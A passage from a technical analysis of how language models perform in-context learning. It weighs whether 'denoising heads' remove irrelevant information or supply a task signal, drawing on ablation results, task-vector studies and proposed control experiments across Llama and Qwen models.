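In three of the four models, the heads matter more when the correct label is missing. Qwen 2.5-3B loses about 6 points of accuracy relative to the control in the ordinary setting and 15 when the label is missing. Llama 3.2-1B is the exception, losing 12 points in the ordinary setting and about 10 when the label is missing, although those 10 points are nearly all the accuracy it had.

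For Qwen 2.5-3B Instruct, the loss with ordinary demonstrations could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18), while the loss with the label unseen probably isn't (p = 0.02). These p-values match a calculation that treats the results for random heads as normally distributed, with a spread equal to the average of the spreads on the six datasets. An average result over six datasets usually varies less than results on a single dataset, so the test is probably conservative.

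The averages hide large differences between datasets. The next table covers only the unseen-label setting. Each cell gives the accuracy without denoising heads, then the accuracy without random heads.

| Dataset | Llama (1B) | Llama (8B) | Qwen | Qwen Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 4.78 / 17.42 | 2.83 / 26.46 | 0.68 / 43.49 | 38.28 / 66.95 |
| MR | 1.27 / 28.01 | 33.69 / 40.67 | 0.88 / 48.24 | 29.49 / 66.54 |
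| FP | 0.00 / 0.68 | 4.69 / 8.84 | 27.25 / 25.31 | 73.82 / 73.65 |
| SST-5 | 0.29 / 3.46 | 3.91 / 6.01 | 1.07 / 5.43 | 10.06 / 13.97 |
| AG News | 0.00 / 14.32 | 0.00 / 31.67 | 38.96 / 38.46 | 43.26 / 43.65 |
| Subjective | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.68 / 0.00 | 30.17 / 13.18 |

In the Qwen models, nearly all of the accuracy lost by removing denoising heads was on the two film review datasets with two labels. On FP and AG News, removing them made about as much difference as removing random heads, and on Subjective the Instruct model did better without them. The Llama models also depend on these heads for AG News. Cho and colleagues call denoising heads the primary source of accuracy when the label is unseen. The results support this for film reviews, but for financial news and topics in the Qwen models, something other than the removed heads must provide most of the accuracy. That could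 include denoising heads in the layers the team didn't search.

The baseline is also unstable. In this experiment, Qwen 2.5-3B with all its heads got 21.88% of the SST-2 queries right when the label was unseen, and removing random heads roughly doubled that. Elsewhere in the paper, Cho and colleagues report 56.05% for the same model, dataset and setting. They don't explain the difference, which may come from the demonstrations drawn. The fall to 0.68% is large compared with any of these figures, but its exact size is uncertain.

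A model that always copied "positive" would get about half the queries right with ordinary demonstrations, but none when the correct label is missing from them. The drop to near-zero accuracy may therefore mean that the model can still do the task but no longer suppresses copying, or that it has gone back to giving off-task answers, as it does without demonstrations. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these failures, although the removal view most directly predicts the second.

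### Other jobs that would look the same

The random-head controls show that denoising heads matter more than other heads in the same layers. Flux is a ratio that also rises when a head adds to the task signal, so the controls don't show that denoising heads remove anything.

For example, if the task directions have a variance of 4 and the other directions have a variance of 6, the flux is 0.40. Removing a head lowers the flux to 0.33 if it reduces the task variance to 3 or if it raises the other variance to 8. The method would count the head as a denoising head in both cases.

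Perhaps the simplest alternative is that these heads bring the content of the review to the last position. The model can't judge the review without that content. When Cho, Kato and colleagues blocked attention from the query's text to the last colon, accuracy fell to about 40%, not far above the 32.5% expected from guessing. A head that picks up "tedious" and "charmless" from the query would attend to sentiment words, increase the variance along the sentiment direction and be essential for the right answer. These effects are all that Cho and colleagues observed about head 15, and none of them involves removal.

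Removing random heads is a weak control for this possibility because many of them may attend little to the query. A better control would remove the same number of heads from the same layers, choosing heads that attend to the query as much as denoising heads do but have little effect on the flux. If accuracy stayed about the same, attention to the query couldn't fully explain the drop in accuracy from removing denoising heads.

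Heads that suppress copying are another possibility. Gao and Gao found 24 heads in Qwen3-4B that suppress the most recent label in the prompt. With balanced demonstrations, removing these heads increased the model's lead for the correct label by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for random heads. But when all the examples are positive and the correct label is negative, the most recent label is always wrong, so these heads should help. They would matter little or even do harm in ordinary prompts and become important when the correct label is missing. Qwen 2.5-3B Instruct shows a similar contrast, though Gao and Gao did not test that model or prompts without the correct label.

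### The resemblance to learning heads

Yang, Cho and Inoue attribute task learning to heads whose output favours the correct label over the others. These learning heads have much in common with denoising heads. They attend mainly to the query, differ more between datasets than recognition heads do and overlap little with induction heads. They also tend to lie in similar layers to induction heads, whereas recognition heads lie deeper. Denoising heads and learning heads could therefore be the same heads, described in one case as removing noise and in the other as favouring the correct label.

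Cho and colleagues do not report how many heads belong to both groups, and Yang, Cho and Inoue do not report it in their main text. The comparison would take little work, since both studies used Llama 3-8B with eight demonstrations and included SST-2, MR and Subjective. The top 3% of that model's 1,024 heads is about 31, and two random sets of 31 would have only about one head in common. The comparison should cover only the layers where Cho and colleagues searched for denoising heads.

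A large overlap would count against the removal view, because learning heads write along the difference between the labels, but a small overlap would be harder to interpret. The learning score uses only a head's direct effect on the label words, while the flux uses directions in the middle of the network that later layers may still have to convert into label words. A head could add a sentiment signal in layer 9 and raise the flux, yet score near zero for learning because its output doesn't yet resemble "positive" or "negative".

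### Correlated heads can mislead

Researchers have already encountered this problem with two other kinds of head. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose average output raises the probability of the right answer when the labels in the prompt are shuffled. The study covered 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of them, no head was in the top 2% on both measures, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But in most models, the top heads of one kind also ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for the other.

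Removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. But when Yin and Steinhardt kept the top function vector heads and removed only the remaining induction heads, accuracy in models with more than a billion parameters fell about as much as it did when random heads were removed. Removing function vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy considerably. Much of the apparent importance of induction heads therefore came from heads that act as both induction heads and function vector heads. In the seven Pythia models they tracked through training, many function vector heads started out as induction heads.

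This result seems to contradict Yang, Cho and Inoue, who found that removing induction heads lowers accuracy sharply, mainly because the model no longer recognizes the set of labels. However, they did not exclude function vector heads from the heads they removed, which may explain part of the difference. The tasks also differ. Classification prompts repeat a few labels, so copying them is useful, but Yin and Steinhardt took most of their tasks from Todd and colleagues, including antonyms and capitals, where the demonstrations rarely contain the query's answer. Yin and Steinhardt also measured induction by a head's attention in random sequences that appear twice, which is weak evidence of how the head treats the labels in a prompt of film reviews.

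Tasks such as naming capitals resemble the unseen-label setting because the model has to produce a word that no demonstration shows. The heads that mattered most on those tasks were function vector heads, which are known to add a task signal. Their average output is the same for every query, so it can't cancel details that vary between queries. This indirectly supports the signal view of unseen labels. But function vector heads attend mostly to the demonstrations' labels, unlike denoising heads, so the two groups are probably different. A function vector head might write the signal that a denoising head uses to find the relevant words in the query.

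Yin and Steinhardt's method could be applied here directly. One would first remove only the denoising heads that are neither learning heads nor function vector heads, then only the learning and function vector heads that are not denoising heads. If accuracy with the label unseen collapsed only after the first removal, denoising heads would have a role of their own. If it collapsed only after the second, their importance would have come from their overlap with the other two types.

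### Splitting a head's output

Even heads with a role of their own need not be removing anything. To find out, researchers could remove part of what each head writes instead of all of it. Let a be a denoising head's output at the last token, and let P be the projection onto the directions that matter for the task. These should include both the directions the trained filter reads and the unembedding rows of the labels, since a head might write toward either. The output then splits into two parts:

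$$a = Pa + (I-P)a$$

The first part can add to the task signal, and the second can cancel other information. The experiment would keep one part for all denoising heads, set the other to zero and measure accuracy when the correct label is missing.

| Part kept | If the heads remove irrelevant information | If they supply the task signal |
|---|---|---|
| Pa | Accuracy collapses | Accuracy survives |
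| (I − P)a | Accuracy survives | Accuracy collapses |

If accuracy collapsed in both cases, either the heads perform both functions or the chosen directions are wrong. The second is a real possibility, because a signal that later layers must translate might lie outside P. Random projections with the same number of dimensions would serve as a control.

It would also help to replace the heads' outputs with their averages, as Yin and Steinhardt did, instead of with zeros. Zeroing a head removes its whole output, including any constant push toward the label words. That push can affect accuracy but not the flux, which depends only on differences between queries. If accuracy dropped with zeroing but not with averaging, the drop would come from losing the constant part, which can't cancel what varies between queries.

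A method used by Gao and Gao could show what the varying part contains. They take two prompts that differ only in the query, run the model on one, and insert the outputs of chosen heads from the other. In Qwen3-4B, the outputs of two heads accounted for 40% of the change in the answer when the query switched class. The same test could be run on denoising heads, using "a tedious western" as the first query and "a joyous western" as the second. If inserting the heads' outputs from the second run changed the answer from "negative" to "positive", the heads would be carrying the sentiment of the review.

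A second pair of prompts would keep the sentiment and change something irrelevant, such as the genre in "a tedious western" and "a tedious musical". If the last colon's state contains the genre and the heads cancel it, their output has to change with the genre, and that change has to oppose the one already in the state.

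## Where the removal account stops applying

All the denoising heads come from prompts with eight demonstrations, but users often describe a task in words instead. Such instructions are awkward for the removal view, because they raise accuracy with hardly any change in eccentricity or covariance flux, as they did on the MR reviews. The table extends the comparison to all six models that Cho and colleagues tested. It gives open-ended accuracy in percent, averaged over the six classification datasets. (The averages in the last two rows follow from the figures for each dataset.)

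| Model | Query only | Instruction | Instruction naming the labels | Eight demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.98 | 13.31 | 24.09 | 71.03 |
| Llama 3-8B | 7.65 | 28.29 | 24.32 | 77.64 |
| Llama 3-13B Instruct | 27.21 | 6.28 | 31.18 | 72.69 |
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 13.44 | 27.86 | 57.29 | 74.84 |
| Qwen 2.5-3B Instruct | 24.25 | 28.38 | 53.52 | 77.24 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 19.76 | 5.96 | 41.21 | 74.42 |

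An instruction that names the labels gives Qwen 2.5-3B 71% of the improvement that eight demonstrations bring, and Llama 3.2-1B 33%. Much of Qwen's shortfall comes from the Subjective dataset, where every model scores zero with either instruction. On the other five datasets, Qwen 2.5-3B averages 68.75% with the labels named and 77.25% with demonstrations, a gap of 8.5 points compared with 17.6 across all six.

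Removal, at least as these two measures define it, therefore can't be the only way a model reaches the right answer to a query. The bare instruction also lowers the average accuracy of two models, perhaps because their answers begin with a word other than the label.

### Changes that the two measures miss

An instruction could change the hidden states a great deal without affecting eccentricity. Suppose it moves the whole cloud of states by a fixed vector, rotates it by Q and scales it by a number c. The covariance Σ then becomes

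$$\Sigma' = c^2\,Q^\top \Sigma\, Q$$

Scaling multiplies every eigenvalue by c², so the largest eigenvalue's share of the total stays the same. The shift and the scaling don't change the flux either, but the rotation does if it turns variance toward or away from the filter's directions.

Simple changes like these seem to account for much of what instructions do. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (Cheng and Kriegeskorte, 2026) tested three language models and three models that also process images. Each model received the same texts or pictures under pairs of prompts, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?". For each pair, Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted maps from the last-token states under one prompt to those under the other, then tested the maps on new texts and pictures. A shift, a rotation and a uniform scaling together explained much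 of the change.

However, the states also came to group by whatever the prompt asked about. Only an affine map, which can stretch and mix directions freely, came close to reproducing this grouping. Cheng and Kriegeskorte also inserted the mapped states into a run with the original prompt. A shift alone brought the answers closer to those of the other prompt, and the affine map brought them closer still.

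Stretching and mixing can change both eccentricity and flux, so it is a little surprising that Cho and colleagues saw almost no effect. However, they compared an instruction with none, while Cheng and Kriegeskorte compared one instruction with another. A cloud grouped by topic can be exactly as elongated as one grouped by emotion.

If instructions work mainly by a shift, it should be possible to extract that shift and add it to a zero-shot run. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, did this by adapting the function vector method to instructions. They used about 50 tasks, and a larger Llama model wrote the instructions. In the best models, adding the extracted vector raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. Adding a fixed vector doesn't change the variances at that layer, so neither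 measure could detect this way of conveying the task there.

The vectors from instructions and from demonstrations come mostly from different attention heads. Of the 20 strongest heads for each, only 4 were the same in the Llama 3.1 8B models and 7 in the Llama 3.2 3B models. Two random sets of 20 would share less than one head on average, so the overlap is too large to be due to chance. Adding both vectors generally worked better than adding either one, which suggests that they carry different information. But for some models, adding the same vector twice did about as well, so part of the benefit comes from adding a larger vector. Davidson and colleagues note that they can't rule out a shared representation that their method doesn't detect.

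### Instructions and examples on the same sentences

Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of prompt more directly in *The Geometry of Prompting*. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write sentences that each combined one of five emotions, one of five topics and one of five intents, such as sarcasm. Versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B without instruction training then classified the sentences, given either an instruction that listed the categories or 1 to 40 examples. For emotions, open-ended accuracy was higher with the instruction than with five or fewer examples, but lower than with more than five.

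They measured how well the states separate the categories by manifold capacity. To calculate it, one projects the states onto randomly chosen directions and finds the number of directions, D*, around which a flat boundary between one category and the rest becomes possible. With P categories, the capacity is

$$\alpha = \frac{P}{D^*}$$

If five emotions need 20 random directions, the capacity is 0.25, and if they need only 10, it is 0.5.

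Kirsanov and colleagues measured the capacity at two places in the prompt. At the tokens of the sentence itself, examples raised it in the early and middle layers, while the instruction hardly changed it. At the last token, both raised it, but even a couple of examples raised it more than the instruction did, although accuracy was still lower than with the instruction. With five examples, accuracy ranged from below 10% to about 60% depending on which examples were drawn, but the capacity barely varied. The model could separate the emotions even in the low-accuracy runs, and it failed because the separation did not line up with the answer words. This supports the signal view, and it also means that one prompt can produce a better state than another and still give worse answers.

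Cho and colleagues cite this work for their own finding that instructions leave the state much as it was. It supports them less than the citation suggests. Their measurements concern the last token, and there the instruction did have a clear effect, from about layer 8 onward. Kirsanov and colleagues attribute most of this effect to a fall in the dimension of each category's cloud, together with a change in how the clouds lie relative to each other. They define dimension as

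$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where the λ's are again the variances along the main directions. Both findings can be right. If the variances change from 4, 3, 2 and 1 to 4, 4, 1 and 1, the dimension falls from 3.33 to 2.94, while eccentricity stays at 0.40. Eccentricity also describes the cloud of all queries together, and a category's cloud can shrink in dimension without much effect on the whole.

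Because every sentence has three labels, the experiment also comes close to the missing test of removal, in which examples of one task precede a query and a probe is used to decode the answer to another. In the late layers, more examples of one task lowered the last-token capacity for the other two. This is some of the best evidence for the removal view, and it does not depend on the low-rank filter. But it does not show that information disappears, since a lower capacity means only that separating the other tasks' categories takes more directions.

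The same trade-off occurred without any examples in the prompt. Kirsanov and colleagues trained soft prompts, which are sequences of vectors placed before the query instead of words. These lowered the capacity for unrelated tasks even more than examples did. They trained the vectors on labelled sentences, so the effect may still depend indirectly on examples. But the result weakens the suggestion by Cho and colleagues that only demonstrations in the prompt cause removal.

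### Capitals and professions

The removal view faces a different difficulty when each input has an answer of its own. From "Paris" one can work out "France", but from "nurse" one can't work out "Florence Nightingale". When the answer Y depends only on the input X, the information that the answer leaves out is

$$H(X \mid Y) = H(X) - H(Y)$$

where H is entropy. For 200 equally likely countries, the input and the answer both have an entropy of log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits, so the difference is zero. For 200 people spread evenly over ten professions, the answer has an entropy of only 3.3 bits, and the model can discard the other 4.3. Cho and colleagues conclude that removal should not occur with one-to-one mappings.

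That conclusion is too strong. The calculation shows that a model must keep track of which country the query names. But the state for "France" may also represent the French language, the euro and the Eiffel Tower along separate directions. These attributes add no entropy once the country is known, yet they could compete with "Paris" for the output just as "President" competes with "Male". Demonstrations could suppress them while leaving the country recoverable.

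The experiments show a difference between the professions and capitals tasks. Cho and colleagues trained filters for both and measured cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p for the right answer. A low-rank filter gave a lower loss than the unfiltered zero-shot run on professions, but no filter of any size did on capitals. In ordinary few-shot prompts, eccentricity showed a clear concentration for professions but no visible stretch of increase for capitals.

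The success on professions may depend less on the state than it appears to. A filter that writes the same vector for every input, as one could for film reviews, in effect assigns each answer a probability equal to its frequency. With ten equally common professions, this gives a loss of log 10, or 2.3 nats, and with 200 capitals it gives 5.3. If the unfiltered model had a loss of 4 on both tasks, a filter that ignored the input would have a lower loss than the model on professions and a higher one on capitals. The loss of the best constant guess would therefore be a better baseline than the zero-shot run.

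### Whether the cut explains the failure

The set-up of the filter experiment might also explain the result on capitals. The last token can't attend to earlier tokens after the filter, so the capital, or at least the country, has to reach the last position before the filter.

A filter with as many dimensions as the state should have an easy solution, which is to pass the state through unchanged and add its trained constant, a fixed vector b, so that h becomes h + b. A function vector does the same thing, and Todd and colleagues used one to get models to name capitals. The family of filters that Cho and colleagues tried therefore includes an intervention known to work on capitals, as long as the last token can still attend to the country.

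The cut could therefore well be the cause. A model might work out the capital at the country's token and move it to the last position only in a late layer. A filter in an early layer would then have too little information to filter, while one in a late layer would leave too few layers to act on the added vector. Hendel and colleagues also tested capitals, and a cut would make their experiment fail, because the model has to retrieve the query after they overwrite the state.

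Insufficient training may also explain the failure. In Llama 3.2-1B, a full-size filter has about 8.4 million weights, and 256 updates may not bring it anywhere near the easy solution, especially with only about 200 countries to learn from. The success on professions is some evidence that the cut is not the cause, because the model has to recall a fact about a person under the same restriction. This holds only if the filter did more there than guess common professions.

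Two further runs would help explain why the filters failed. The first would apply the cut without any filter. If the zero-shot loss on capitals rose sharply, the cut alone would do damage that the filter then has to repair. The second would train the same filters without the cut. If they succeeded, their failure with the cut would be little evidence about whether removal can work on one-to-one mappings.

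### A mapping and its inverse in one prompt

Cho and colleagues regard *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* as reaching a similar conclusion about one-to-one mappings. Its subject is a different failure, however, and its argument is more precise. It starts from the conjecture that an inserted task vector does the work of a single demonstration, a weighted blend of the original ones. (The version published at ICLR 2026 speaks of one representative demonstration distilled from the originals.)

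In a simplified transformer, whose attention weights do not pass through softmax, one can write down what a single demonstration is able to express. With n demonstrations, such a model predicts the answer to a query x as Wx, where, up to a constant factor,

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i^\top$$

If a task vector blends the demonstrations into one input x̄ and one answer ȳ, this sum reduces to W = ȳx̄ᵀ. This matrix has rank one, so it maps every query to a multiple of ȳ.

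That may be enough for a task that goes in one direction, but not for a prompt such as "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", which mixes a mapping with its inverse. W must then satisfy both y = Wx and x = Wy. Since W maps every input to a multiple of one vector, x and y must be multiples of each other, so y = cx for some number c. Then x = Wy = cWx = cy = c²x, so c is 1 or −1. A rank-one matrix can therefore copy an input or reverse its sign, but it can't swap two unrelated vectors.

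For example, let the letter "a" be (1, 0) and "A" be (0, 1). The demonstrations "a → A" and "A → a" together give a matrix that swaps the coordinates, which solves the task. Blending them equally gives x̄ = ȳ = (0.5, 0.5), and the resulting matrix sends "a" to (0.25, 0.25), which is equally far from "a" and "A".

The experiments gave ten demonstrations to an early LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. Each cell in the table shows percent accuracy, first with the demonstrations and then with the task vector.

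| Task | One direction | The reverse | Both mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 100 / 91 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 55 |
| English to French | 83 / 84 | 82 / 70 | 54 / 35 |
| Verb to its "-ing" form | 99 / 95 | 100 / 97 | 80 / 41 |
| Singular to plural | 88 / 78 | 94 / 89 | 76 / 51 |

Letter case is the clearest result. With the vector, the model still produced the right letter but chose between upper and lower case almost at random, much as in the worked example. The drop for French is harder to interpret because the model also did badly there with the demonstrations in the prompt. The theory correctly predicted two exceptions. Copying, where x = y, reached 98% with the vector, and antonyms reached 73%, compared with 83% with demonstrations. Antonyms correspond only roughly to x = −y, since the vectors for "happy" and "sad" are not exact opposites.

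If the problem is that one vector represents only one demonstration, using several vectors should help. The researchers tested this on a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model by inserting a separate vector at every arrow of a prompt that still contained one to four demonstrations. On the mixed tasks, this raised accuracy by 1.3 to 2.1 points over a single vector. The gain fits the prediction but is small compared with the losses in the table.

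None of this explains why the filter fails on capitals. Naming a capital is a mapping in one direction, which a single task vector handles well. The vector fails when the model must decide the direction of the mapping for each query. This result limits the simplest form of the signal view, in which one fixed vector contains everything that demonstrations contribute, but it has no direct bearing on removal.

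### Translation and curved features

Cho and colleagues also tested translation from English to Chinese. Their prompt has the form "sentence: …, translation:" and doesn't name the target language, so a zero-shot state might represent several possible output languages, with one dominant. According to the removal account, examples with Chinese translations should suppress the other languages. If Chinese is not dominant at first, eccentricity should fall and then rise. Cho and colleagues observed this pattern in Llama 3.2-1B.

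This is weaker support than the classification results, because a growing task signal could cause the same dip. The flux would at least show whether the states concentrate in useful directions, but measuring it requires a trained filter, and no linear filter worked for translation. Cho and colleagues suggest that the outputs of a generative task lie on a curved surface, which a linear filter can't isolate.

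Suppose the states lie on curves, with those for one answer on a circle of radius 1 and those for another on a circle of radius 2 around the same centre. Distance from the centre separates the two answers perfectly, but no straight line does. No linear filter can keep this distance and discard each point's angle, which the task doesn't need. A filter that keeps only one coordinate gives many points on different circles the same value, and a filter that keeps both coordinates preserves the angle along with the answer.

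Curvature could thus explain why a filter has to keep more directions, but not why a large filter would fail. The model's later layers are nonlinear and could calculate the radius themselves if both coordinates reached them. If filters of every size fail on translation, the cut is again a plausible reason, because the last token has to begin a Chinese sentence using only the information that reached it before the filter.

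Other evidence on nonlinearity is mixed. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) predicts, from a query's zero-shot state, how demonstrations would change that state. A small two-layer network reached 77.74% accuracy, higher than a linear map, so the effect of demonstrations seems to be partly nonlinear. But for changes of instruction, Cheng and Kriegeskorte found that an affine map came close to reproducing the new grouping.

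### The models and tasks tested

Cho and colleagues tested six open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. The largest is unusual because it is a variant of a Meta model published by another developer, and the team ran it with its weights compressed to four bits. They searched for its denoising heads only on SST-2. Six of their nine datasets are short classification tasks with at most five labels.

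Within this range, we can infer little about removal from model size. Accuracy with eight demonstrations lies between 71% and 78% for all six models, and accuracy with an instruction depends more on the model family than on the number of parameters. Kirsanov and colleagues and Davidson and colleagues compared instructions with examples, but both stopped at 8 billion parameters, so their comparisons don't extend the range either. The signal view has support from larger models, because Yang and colleagues measured alignment in Llama 2 70B and Todd and colleagues extracted working function vectors from it.

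Cho and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In such a model, the state at the end of the prompt determines only how the reasoning begins. The model often writes hundreds of tokens before it answers, and these may name the task. Removal could therefore happen at the end of the prompt, just before the answer, or not at all, so a test would have to measure the states at both positions.
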